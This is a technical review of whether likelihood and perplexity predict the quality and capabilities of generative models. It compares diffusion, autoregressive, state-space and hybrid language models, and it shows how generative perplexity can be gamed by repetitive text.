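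*STARFlow* (2025) extended the approach to large, high-resolution images. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, then studied how much noise to use. With too little, images had rich texture but poor overall structure, and with too much they were well structured but blurry. They therefore trained one flow for likelihood at many noise levels. The flow first generates a very noisy image, then cleans it up in steps using the gradient of its own log-likelihood. Five steps were enough to produce good-looking images, and the method considerably narrowed the gap to diffusion models.

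Likelihood on noisy images may predict how samples look better than likelihood on exact pixels does. Kingma and Gao proved that if the diffusion loss never gives less weight to higher noise levels than to lower ones, it is equivalent to a likelihood bound on images with added noise. Such weightings matched or slightly improved on the best FID scores in most of their experiments. They suggested training autoregressive models on the same objective and comparing them with diffusion models on held-out data, but did not run that experiment.

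## Diffusion language models against autoregressive ones

Lee and colleagues found that likelihood did not reliably track quality across families of translation models. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) studied models that write general text, comparing an autoregressive model with three kinds of diffusion model. They concluded that perplexity is informative within a diffusion family but can mislead across families. In their main example, a diffusion model has worse perplexity than the autoregressive model but scores higher on school mathematics. This example depends on the reported perplexities, most of which are bounds rather than exact values.

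### How the models generate text

A *masked* diffusion model starts from a row of blanks. The network predicts a token for every blank at once, the sampler keeps a few of the predictions, and the network then predicts the remaining blanks again, using the tokens already kept. To train it, developers blank out a random share of the tokens in real text and have the network fill them in. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source diffusion language models work this way. Filling several blanks per step saves time, but the network chooses those tokens independently, so they can be inconsistent with each other, as in non-autoregressive translation. The standard version cannot change them later.

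A *uniform-state* model starts from random tokens instead of blanks. At each step it can replace any token, including one it has already changed, so it can correct its own mistakes. This is especially useful when there are few steps. But prediction is harder because the network has to identify which tokens are noise as well as what should replace them. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the noise tokens were marked, the task would be the same as in masked diffusion.

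An *interpolating* model combines masked diffusion with autoregression. In Eso-LM, the one Sahoo and colleagues tested, a diffusion stage can fill in some tokens in parallel, and an autoregressive stage fills in the rest from left to right. They trained and tested it with the diffusion stage generating every token, so in their experiments it was a masked diffusion model in which each token could draw only on tokens revealed before it. This restriction makes predictions worse, but it lets the model store and reuse earlier computations, as autoregressive models do.

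### What their perplexities measure

An autoregressive model's perplexity is exact, while diffusion models usually report one that comes from a likelihood bound, the ELBO. For masked models the bound is

ELBO(x) = E[(1/t) Σ log Q(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

where t is a masking rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the masked tokens. Dividing by t compensates for scoring only a share t of the text. The result equals the average log-likelihood over all the orders in which the model could reveal the tokens one at a time.

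Suppose a model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.08 if it reveals the first token first and 0.02 if it reveals the second token first. With a random order, the text's true probability is 0.05, which is a perplexity of 4.47 per token. The bound instead averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of 0.04 and a perplexity of 5. If the model always works from left to right in practice, the probability is 0.08 and the perplexity is 3.54. So the bound can overstate the model's perplexity both because it is loose and because it assumes a random order, which hardly anyone uses.

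The bound's looseness depends on how much the model's predictions vary with the order. In a uniform-state model, the hidden variables are instead noisy texts in which a token can change many times, so the looseness is different too. Nobody can generally compute it, which is why *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) calls comparisons between such bounds unreliable. *SOL* (2026) adds that many generative language models have no valid bound.

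A new kind of bound can also make perplexity look much better. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 8.98 for its masked model on web text, compared with 31.03 for an ordinary masked model and 20.49 for an autoregressive one, with both baselines retrained on the same data. For masking, the loss in the paper's bound is the usual one without the factor 1/t, so it is lower for any network. The formula also includes a constant that doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Leaving it out wouldn't affect training, but it would make the published perplexities too low. On Wikipedia text the two masked models score about the same (46.49 and 45.42), which is hard to reconcile with a threefold difference on web text. The paper's claim to have beaten autoregressive models needs more support.

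*TUBE* (2026) adds an upper bound on a diffusion model's likelihood to the usual lower bound. In one setting with few denoising steps, the two bounds place the diffusion model's perplexity between 30.87 and 39.08, while an autoregressive model's exact perplexity is 22.46. The autoregressive model's lead in that setting therefore cannot be an artefact of the bound.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact likelihood of masked models. Most large masked models choose the next position by a fixed rule, such as filling the blank where the network is most confident. Under a fixed rule, only one order can produce a given text, so the tester can replay the generation with the true tokens and add up their log-probabilities. On web text, the perplexity of MDLM, a standard masked model, was 22.98 when estimated from a bound and 21.86 when computed exactly, compared with 17.54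 for an autoregressive model, so the bound accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The method doesn't work for samplers that revise tokens, so uniform-state models still need bounds.

### How much compute each family needs

Sahoo and colleagues trained all four kinds of model on the same text, with the same tokenizer, at five compute budgets. For each budget they tried many model sizes and estimated the lowest validation loss that it could buy. They then fitted a curve to the results for each family and measured how much more compute a diffusion model needs to reach the autoregressive model's loss:

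| Model | Family | Compute needed to match autoregressive loss |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Masked diffusion | about 14 times |
| Duo | Uniform-state diffusion | about 23 times |
| Eso-LM | Interpolating diffusion | about 32 times |

The figure for MDLM was 16 when the model was trained on the bound itself. A simpler loss without the 1/t weight made training less noisy and lowered the figure to 14, though evaluation still used the proper bound.

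Turok and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison between masked and autoregressive models. At the largest budget, the autoregressive loss was 2.436 nats per token. The masked loss was 2.897 by the bound and 2.825 by exact scoring from left to right. That difference of 0.07 nats cut the compute ratio from 15.9 to 9.4. These ratios look large because loss falls very slowly with compute.

The difference between 14 and 23 is about as small. It corresponds to roughly 3% of the loss, or 0.09 nats per token, using the slope that Turok and colleagues fitted for masked models. Exact scoring lowered the masked models' loss by nearly that much, and nobody knows how much it would lower Duo's. So the autoregressive model's lead in likelihood is secure, but the order of MDLM and Duo is less certain.

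von Rütte and colleagues found a similar gap between masked and uniform-state models. It was 3.2% at a budget of 10¹⁸ operations and shrank to 1.7% at 10²¹. They expect uniform-state models to catch up eventually, because the harder task needs a larger network.

### The mathematics result

Sahoo and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each of the four kinds on 2.1 trillion tokens. They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model picks the answer to which it gives the highest likelihood, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions. Before the GSM8K test, they fine-tuned each model on 385,000 worked examples.

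| Model | Multiple choice, average of six | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 56.9% | 62.9% |
| MDLM | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| Duo | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Eso-LM | 41.1% | 33.4% |
| Guessing | 35.0% | – |

The autoregressive model scored highest on all six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among the diffusion models, Duo did best on four and MDLM on two, though most gaps were small. The average scores follow the likelihood ranking, except that MDLM and Duo are nearly tied.

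This agreement arises partly because the tests use likelihood to choose each model's answers. For the diffusion models, they also had to use a bound on the likelihood instead of its exact value. When Turok and colleagues replaced the bound with exact likelihood in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model, its accuracy rose on all six of their tasks, by an average of 2.5 or 4.2 points depending on the order of generation. The use of bounds probably explains only part of the autoregressive lead. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning that both studies used, exact scoring added at most 1.9 points to LLaDA's accuracy, while the autoregressive model beat MDLM by 15.9 points.

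On GSM8K, Duo came first despite its worse likelihood. The test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/1319 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1319)

The standard error of the difference between Duo and the autoregressive model is 1.9 percentage points. Duo's lead of 2.9 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. Duo's lead of 7.0 points over MDLM is 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

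The paper's appendix weakens the comparison with MDLM. The team tried six learning-rate settings for each of the three main models and said they reported the best, but MDLM reached 61.7% at a different setting from the one that produced its reported 58.8%. Using the higher figure reduces Duo's lead to 4.1 points, or 2.2 standard errors.

The same appendix contains more evidence for Duo. After five epochs of fine-tuning, Duo beat both the autoregressive model and MDLM at all six settings. Its scores ranged from 60.5% to 66.0%, and the autoregressive model's from 50.7% to 62.9%. The six comparisons share test questions and pretrained models, so they aren't independent, but they make it unlikely that Duo won because of a lucky choice of setting. However, the autoregressive model did best at the lowest peak learning rate tested, so an even lower one might have closed the gap.

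Eso-LM's 33.4% comes from a single setting, so it is weak evidence of how good that family could be. All of these results come from one pretraining run per model. They are fairly convincing evidence that a uniform-state model can match an autoregressive one on GSM8K despite worse likelihood, but it remains uncertain whether Duo is better.

von Rütte and colleagues offer little further evidence on mathematics. Their 3-billion-parameter uniform-state model scored 2.05% on GSM8K and the masked one 1.67%, a difference of about five questions. Neither had seen dedicated mathematics data. On their six multiple-choice tasks the masked model, which had the better bound, averaged 47.9% to the uniform-state model's 46.6%.

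### Speed and sample quality

The usual argument for diffusion is speed, since one run of the network can produce several tokens. Sahoo and colleagues measured how many tokens per second each model could generate at a given sample quality, using the smaller models from their compute study. The autoregressive model had the best samples but was slow, so it was the best choice only below 200 tokens per second. Duo was best between 200 and 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM was best between 400 and 600. MDLM was not the best choice at any speed, although it has the best likelihood of the three diffusion models.

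Duo's speed and mathematics results come from different ways of generating text. On GSM8K, every model generated one token at a time from left to right, and Duo produced 24.6 tokens per second, slightly fewer than the autoregressive model's 25.6. The study doesn't show how accurate Duo would be if it generated several tokens at once.

The speed comparison also measures quality by *generative perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a model's samples are to a separate, fixed autoregressive model, in this case Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Lower scores are supposed to mean better samples. The metric works for any model that can produce samples, so it has become the standard score for diffusion language models.

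### How repetition improves generative perplexity

Let Q be the model under test, P the distribution of real text, J the fixed scoring model and L the length of each text. Then

log(held-out perplexity) = (H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)) ÷ L

log(generative perplexity) = (H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ J)) ÷ L

H(P) is the same for every model, but H(Q) is the entropy of the model's samples, which falls when the samples are less varied. A model that always outputs the one text to which J assigns the highest probability has the lowest possible generative perplexity.

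Researchers try to catch this by also reporting *unigram entropy*, which measures how evenly a sample spreads its tokens over different words. It is low for a text that repeats "the the the". Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, got around it without training anything. One of their generators lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end:

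| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| List of 400 common tokens, repeated | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 5.43 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 |

The list beats every trained model in this table on both scores, even though it is the same meaningless text every time. The scoring model can presumably predict most of the list by copying once it begins to repeat. On a collection of news sentences, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real sentences scored 56.9.

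Scoring more samples wouldn't help. Generative perplexity and unigram entropy are both computed on each text separately and then averaged, so they don't show whether the texts are all alike. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that for any two scores of this kind, a generator that produces at most two distinct texts can achieve the best possible trade-off. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that for any collection of texts of equal length, three texts of that length are enough to match its generative perplexity and average unigram entropy exactly.

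Trained models are not usually this degenerate, but small differences in variety still matter. If KL(Q ‖ J) stays the same, lowering the entropy by 0.21 nats per token multiplies generative perplexity by e^(−0.21), or about 0.81. Duo's unigram entropy in the table is 0.21 below MDLM's, and multiplying MDLM's generative perplexity of 110.5 by this factor gives 89.6, close to Duo's 90.8. Unigram entropy is only a rough guide to the entropy of whole texts, so this doesn't prove that reduced variety explains all of Duo's advantage. But Sahoo and colleagues also saw slightly lower diversity in Duo's samples, which may explain some of its lead in their speed comparison.

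### Two proposed replacements

Pynadath and colleagues propose comparing curves instead of single scores. Lowering the sampling temperature makes text less varied and more predictable, so each model can produce many combinations of entropy and generative perplexity. They plot these combinations as a curve for each model and compare the models at equal entropy. In their experiments, varying the temperature between 0.875 and 1.0 was enough to reverse the ranking of MDLM, Duo and CANDI (a hybrid diffusion model). At the entropy of typical web text, Duo had the best generative perplexity. When they matched the models to the perplexity of real text, CANDI did best.

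They describe the entropies behind these reversals as within about 0.3 of each other, although their table includes a gap of 0.8. Even a gap of 0.3 nats can change generative perplexity by 35%, so their point holds. But the curves still use unigram entropy, which is only valid if it ranks models by how varied their output really is. The repeated list is a counterexample, because it would look excellent on such a plot despite its repetition.

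Franca and Tong recommend a set of measures. Language models judge pairs of samples for quality, separate checks measure variety within and between samples, and several *distributional* measures compare the whole collection of samples with real text. One of these fits a compressor to each collection and counts the extra bits it needs to encode the other. They tested 12 trained models on web text. These are the ranks of five of them, including human ratings of their opening words:

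| Model | Generative perplexity | Distributional measures | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 1st | 12th | 9th |
| Plaid | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Autoregressive | 4th | 1st | 5th |
| Duo | 10th | 8th | 10th |
| MDLM | 12th | 4th | 11th |

CoBit-M, a diffusion model, went from first to last because its samples were much too similar to one another. With more denoising steps, its generative perplexity improved until it was better than that of real text, but its samples moved further from real text on a distributional measure. MDLM rose from last to fourth and overtook Duo, although Duo ranked slightly above MDLM on the distributional measures for the news sentences.

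The human ratings support generative perplexity more than the paper does. Across the 12 models, its Kendall's tau with human preference is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the language model that the paper recommends as a judge and 0.15 for the average distributional rank. Generative perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a single short text from an ordinary trained model reads. Readers saw only 35 words of each sample, so they could not have noticed if a model kept producing similar texts. The ratings are also noisy. They come from 300 comparisons in all, and two of the models ranked above real text.

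Most of the distributional measures depend on a neural network that turns text into features, and changing that network moved one model from second place to ninth. The compression measure avoids this problem, but it uses only short stretches of context.

### Where held-out likelihood does well

No model can improve its held-out likelihood by repeating itself. A model that produced only the repeated list would score very badly, since it would give almost no probability to real text. But as with images, a model that repeats itself most of the time and otherwise writes normally might lose very little likelihood.

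Turok and colleagues tested likelihood directly against generative perplexity by applying different samplers to the same trained network. The decoder doesn't affect held-out likelihood in an autoregressive model, but in a masked model the order in which the sampler fills blanks changes the probability of each text, so exact likelihood can rank the samplers. The team compared three rules for choosing which blanks to fill, at four speeds and with two networks. For each comparison, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 judge about 500 pairs of samples.

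The judge had a clear preference in 14 of the 24 comparisons. Exact likelihood matched all 14 of these preferences, and generative perplexity matched 8. All six of generative perplexity's errors came from the smaller, 110-million-parameter network. When that network filled several blanks at once from left to right, it produced the most repetitive text, which generative perplexity ranked best and the judge ranked worst. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, both measures matched all of the judge's clear preferences.

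The evidence that likelihood correctly ranks separately trained models within one diffusion family is weaker. Kuleshov and colleagues report that diffusion models trained from scratch do better on benchmarks when their perplexity is lower. In von Rütte and colleagues' study, the 10-billion-parameter uniform-state model beat the 3-billion-parameter one on all seven tasks, but it also had ten times the training compute, so almost any measure would have ranked it higher.

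Developers don't choose between families on perplexity alone. Kuleshov and colleagues write that masked models typically reach better perplexities, while uniform-state models can correct errors and so generate faster. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma Diffusion is a uniform-state model. Google built it from an existing autoregressive model instead of training it from scratch, which avoids much of the extra compute that Sahoo and colleagues measured.

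## Transformers and state-space models trained on the same data

Transformers and state-space models such as Mamba are both autoregressive and have exact likelihoods, so comparing them avoids the likelihood bounds that complicate any comparison of diffusion and autoregressive language models. When researchers train both on the same text with the same tokenizer, architecture is the main remaining difference.

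### How each architecture uses earlier text

For every token, an attention layer in a Transformer computes three vectors, called a key k, a value v and a query q. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far and averages the values, giving more weight to closer matches:

oₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ)

An attention layer can give nearly all the weight to a token that matches exactly, however far back it is. To do this, the layer has to store a key and a value for every token.

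*Linear attention* leaves out the exponential, so the layer can add all the keys and values into one matrix S of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Mamba and other state-space models use similar updates, with a rule for forgetting older text. Their memory has a fixed size, but new information is added to the old and can interfere with it. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that after about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 268 million numbers, while the type of linear layer they use stores 0.55 million.

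### One curve for both architectures

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study whether models with the same held-out likelihood do equally well on test questions. Most of their own models were Llama-type Transformers with 417 million parameters and Mamba models with 420 million, each trained on text from FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile. They also included public GPT, Llama and Mamba models.

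For each combination of architecture and training data, they compared the loss (the average negative log-likelihood) on held-out text with the loss on test questions. The two followed a shifted power law:

test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, halving the avoidable loss on ordinary text also halves the avoidable loss on the test.

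Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data had nearly the same curve, while changing the data moved the curve a lot. Model size, optimizer settings and context lengths between 1,024 and 3,076 tokens made almost no difference. The effect is visible in four of their models, which have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu although none of them trained on it:

| Architecture | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
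|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The last four columns are losses on test questions, so lower is better. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday reasoning, switching the architecture changes the loss by at most 0.04, while switching the training data changes it by 0.3 to 0.4. Training on C4 gives better results on those two tests, and training on the Pile does so on the school and exam questions in ARC-Easy and MMLU.

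Architecture sometimes affects loss on a single test. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a validation loss of 2.90, but Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. A smaller pair showed a similar difference. With the other two training sets, Mamba had no consistent advantage on ARC-Easy.

The test loss in this study is itself a measure of likelihood, since it is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer after reading the question. Like perplexity in speech recognition, it ignores the wrong alternatives, so the model with the lower test loss can still pick the wrong answer. Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, never rose above chance, yet its loss there fitted the power law as well as it did on the other tests. So the study shows that likelihood on ordinary text predicts likelihood on correct answers.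 It didn't measure how well the models write, and its results are less informative about accuracy than about loss.

### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) generalized this result into a principle they call the *perplexity-capability correspondence*. Under this principle, models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, whatever their size, settings or architecture.

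They use the principle to justify comparing designs on small models. If one design reaches every perplexity with less compute than another, it also reaches every capability with less compute. This would hold even for a task on which scores sometimes fall as perplexity improves, because both designs' scores would fall at the same perplexities.

The principle goes beyond the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which concerned losses on correct answers. Lourie and colleagues add some evidence about accuracy. They trained Llama-type Transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters, some with randomly chosen numbers of layers and attention heads, and tested them on six multiple-choice tasks. Models with equal loss had similar scores, with some noise, even when the team moved the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range.

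All these models were Transformers with a context of 1,024 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the principle extends to Mamba. Very small models also have to guess on hard questions, so they will score the same on those questions whatever their perplexities. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking the correspondence in each new comparison. They also say that it fails when the training data changes, which is a problem for comparing public models from different developers.

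### Copying and phone books

Some models trained on the same data have nearly equal perplexity but very different abilities to retrieve something from their context. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, first proved a limit on copying. Suppose a model's memory can be in M different states, and it has to repeat a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D. Each state leads to only one output, so the model can reproduce at most M of the D^L possible strings, and its error rate is at least

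1 − M ÷ D^L

A Transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. In practice, text is often too short to reach the limit. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model with enough memory still has to learn to use it. When the team trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba.

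"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" compared public Pythia Transformers and Mamba state-space models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. The models read a made-up phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer beat the largest Mamba model, which has about seven times as many parameters. It was also much better at copying passages of ordinary text.

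The difference also appeared on SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension. The largest Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

Mamba has difficulty when it must retain everything in its input because any part might be needed later. In one synthetic task, a model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what followed it. Mamba did badly on long strings when the sequence to look for was given after the string. When the sequence was given first, Mamba was perfect even on strings much longer than those in training, presumably because it could discard everything that didn't match.

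These results show that lower perplexity does not always mean greater capability. Someone choosing by likelihood would pick Mamba at each size, even though Pythia is much better at looking things up.

### Why average likelihood hides the gap

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, had already found where such differences appear in likelihood. They trained 17 models on the Pile, some with attention and some with designs that need less computation, and measured likelihood separately on tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data. For example, after a text has mentioned "Tim Rice" once, "Rice" is easy to predict the next time "Tim" appears.

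These are the perplexities of three models with about 360 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV, a recurrent design, had an overall perplexity less than 4% higher than the attention model's. Its perplexity was nearly twice as high on recall tokens and slightly lower on all other tokens. Recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the designs that use less compute. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

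If p is the share of recall tokens, the difference in average loss between two models is

Δ = p × Δ_recall + (1 − p) × Δ_other

RWKV's loss is 0.66 nats higher than attention's on recall tokens, but this adds only 0.042 nats to its average loss. RWKV's loss is 0.010 nats lower on the other tokens, which offsets about a quarter of that increase.

In more recent models, the small lead elsewhere can outweigh the recall deficit entirely. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With this text and tokenizer, only 1.7% of tokens were recall tokens. This is how Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a recent kind of linear attention, compared with ordinary attention:

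| Tokens | Share of text | KDA's loss minus attention's, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 98.3% | −0.02 |
| Recall tokens | 1.7% | +0.12 |
| Recall tokens first seen 512 or more tokens earlier | 0.3% | +0.33 |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. Weighting the first two rows by their shares gives KDA a lead of about 0.018 nats in held-out log-likelihood. Its large deficit on distant recall lowers its average by only 0.001 nats.

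Nearly every token in the answer to a phone-book lookup requires recall, while few tokens in web text do. A model's average loss on web text is therefore a poor guide to how well it does such lookups, because averaging hides a weakness at recall. The weakness is clear in the loss on recall tokens alone, so likelihood measured on those tokens is still informative.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues probably saw so little effect of architecture because their test questions were mostly short and required general knowledge rather than finding the answer in a long text. Predicting most tokens on the web depends on the same kind of knowledge.

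Whether the gap appears can also depend on the test's format. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compares a Transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. Mamba-2 averaged 68.56% across five common tests, slightly above the Transformer's 67.87%. But on MMLU with five example questions in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29.19% and the Transformer scored 46.28%. Guessing gives 25%.

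MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for the letter of the correct one, so a model has to link an answer to its letter. The loss that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used doesn't require that step, so it could miss a model's failure to make the link. The MMLU gap shrank with more training, to 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion tokens, but the Mamba-2 model still had difficulty looking up phone numbers.

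### Recall can improve while likelihood gets worse

Lindqvist and Orvieto asked whether linear attention lacks the memory for recall or doesn't learn to use it. They had models read a passage and then predict each token of an exact repetition, given the correct tokens before it. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the attention model got 95.4% right. A model with DeltaNet, another kind of linear attention, got 56%, although its perplexity on ordinary text was only about 4% higher. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to 50%, which it could reach without having seen the passage. The attention model scored 33% at that length because the passage and its copy together exceeded the context length used in training.

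After further training on copying alone, DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens with the same amount of memory. So it had enough memory, but training on ordinary text had put little pressure on it to learn to copy. The extra training also reduced its accuracy at predicting ordinary text with no earlier copy in the context, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

A milder treatment worsened perplexity less. During the last fifth of training, the team repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Across four kinds of linear attention, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, but average perplexity on two standard text collections got worse by 2.0, so a developer choosing by perplexity would reject the version with better recall.

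### Hybrid models

Many developers now combine the two approaches by keeping attention in a minority of layers. In experiments by Waleffe and colleagues, a hybrid with four attention layers and 24 Mamba-2 layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests. A version adapted to long texts looked up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to see how much full attention a hybrid needs. Going from no full-attention layers to one for every three linear layers raised the average score on RULER, a set of tests that mostly require finding things in long texts, from 0.256 to 0.397. The average on six short tests barely changed, from 0.472 to 0.479. They call the short-test results "language modeling performance", but the scores are accuracies, so they don't directly show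 how likelihood changed.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) offers a possible explanation of why a few attention layers are enough. It reports that in hybrid models the attention layers do the lookup, while the linear layers help determine what to look up.

The largest close comparison is by Merrill and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer with a very similar training recipe. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The hybrid was therefore probably already ahead on MMLU when the two had equal loss, which suggests that equal loss does not mean equal capability.

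Its better likelihood didn't carry over to every task. These are the average scores after the main stage of training, and again after *mid-training*, a shorter stage on selected data:

| Tasks | Olmo 3 | Hybrid | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
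| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid was worse at code and general questions before mid-training but better at everything in the table afterwards. The new data raised both models' code scores by more than 12 points, about five times the initial gap between the architectures.

On RULER, which model scored higher depended on the length of the text. When the team extended both models to long texts by the same method, Olmo 3 led by 95.8 to 92.8 at about 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9 at about 64,000. Attention in every layer therefore wasn't always an advantage, even for retrieval from context.

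## Public language models from different developers

Meta and Alibaba each choose their own training data, tokenizer and model sizes, so a comparison of Llama and Qwen models lacks the control that researchers have when they train Transformers and state-space models on the same text. An early study of many public models still found a very strong correlation between likelihood and task performance. This might seem surprising, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data shifts the relation between likelihood and test performance.

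### A straight line through 31 models

In 2024 Huang and colleagues compared bits per character with scores on 12 benchmarks for 31 public models, of which 19 were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. Averaged over all the texts and benchmarks, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of −0.93 (negative because fewer bits are better). This figure can cover only the 19 general-purpose models, since the specialised ones weren't tested on every benchmark. A model that needed 0.01 fewer bits per character scored roughly two points higher, and scores were typically within about three points of the fitted line.

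The text was the newest available, from June to October 2023, so that few models could have trained on it. This control is imperfect because a new crawl of the web also picks up old pages, and some of the models, such as Jamba, came out in 2024. Every model had the same 1,900-token window, long enough for all the benchmark questions. All were *base models*, which have learned to predict general text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots.

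The correlation was just as strong within each area:

| Area | Text | Models | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau, models up to 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 19 | −0.935 | 0.62 |
| Coding | Python code | 28 | −0.937 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 19 | −0.953 | 0.89 |

The models range from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. The last column therefore gives Kendall's tau for only the smaller models, using their published scores and counting a pair as agreeing if the model with fewer bits has the higher score. Agreement is still high for code and mathematics. Models of similar size differ a lot in how much code they trained on, which affects both measures.

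For general knowledge, the result depends more on model size. Among the six largest general-purpose models, likelihood and the average knowledge score rank seven pairs in the same order and seven in the opposite order, with one tie. All six models score between 61.0 and 63.2, so the disagreements may be mostly noise. Still, likelihood would not have helped someone predict which of these models had the higher knowledge scores.

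### What weakened the correlation

Likelihood predicts task scores better when the text it is measured on resembles the task. In the published figures for the 16 general-purpose models other than Qwen, mathematics scores have a correlation of −0.97 with bits per character on mathematics papers, but only −0.79 with bits per character on web pages. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared knowledge scores with likelihood on code. They also found that likelihood on textbooks predicted scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, better than likelihood on web pages did (−0.93 against −0.89). For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, likelihood on a mixture of code and mathematics papers was a better predictor than likelihood on either alone.

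Bits per byte may not predict a benchmark score well even when it is measured on the benchmark's own text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* tested trained models with different tokenizers on such text, usually each problem followed by its reference answer. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K and two coding tests, the correlation between bits per byte and the score was weak and noisy. This result contrasts with that of Huang and colleagues, possibly because the models were closer in quality, which would weaken the correlation.

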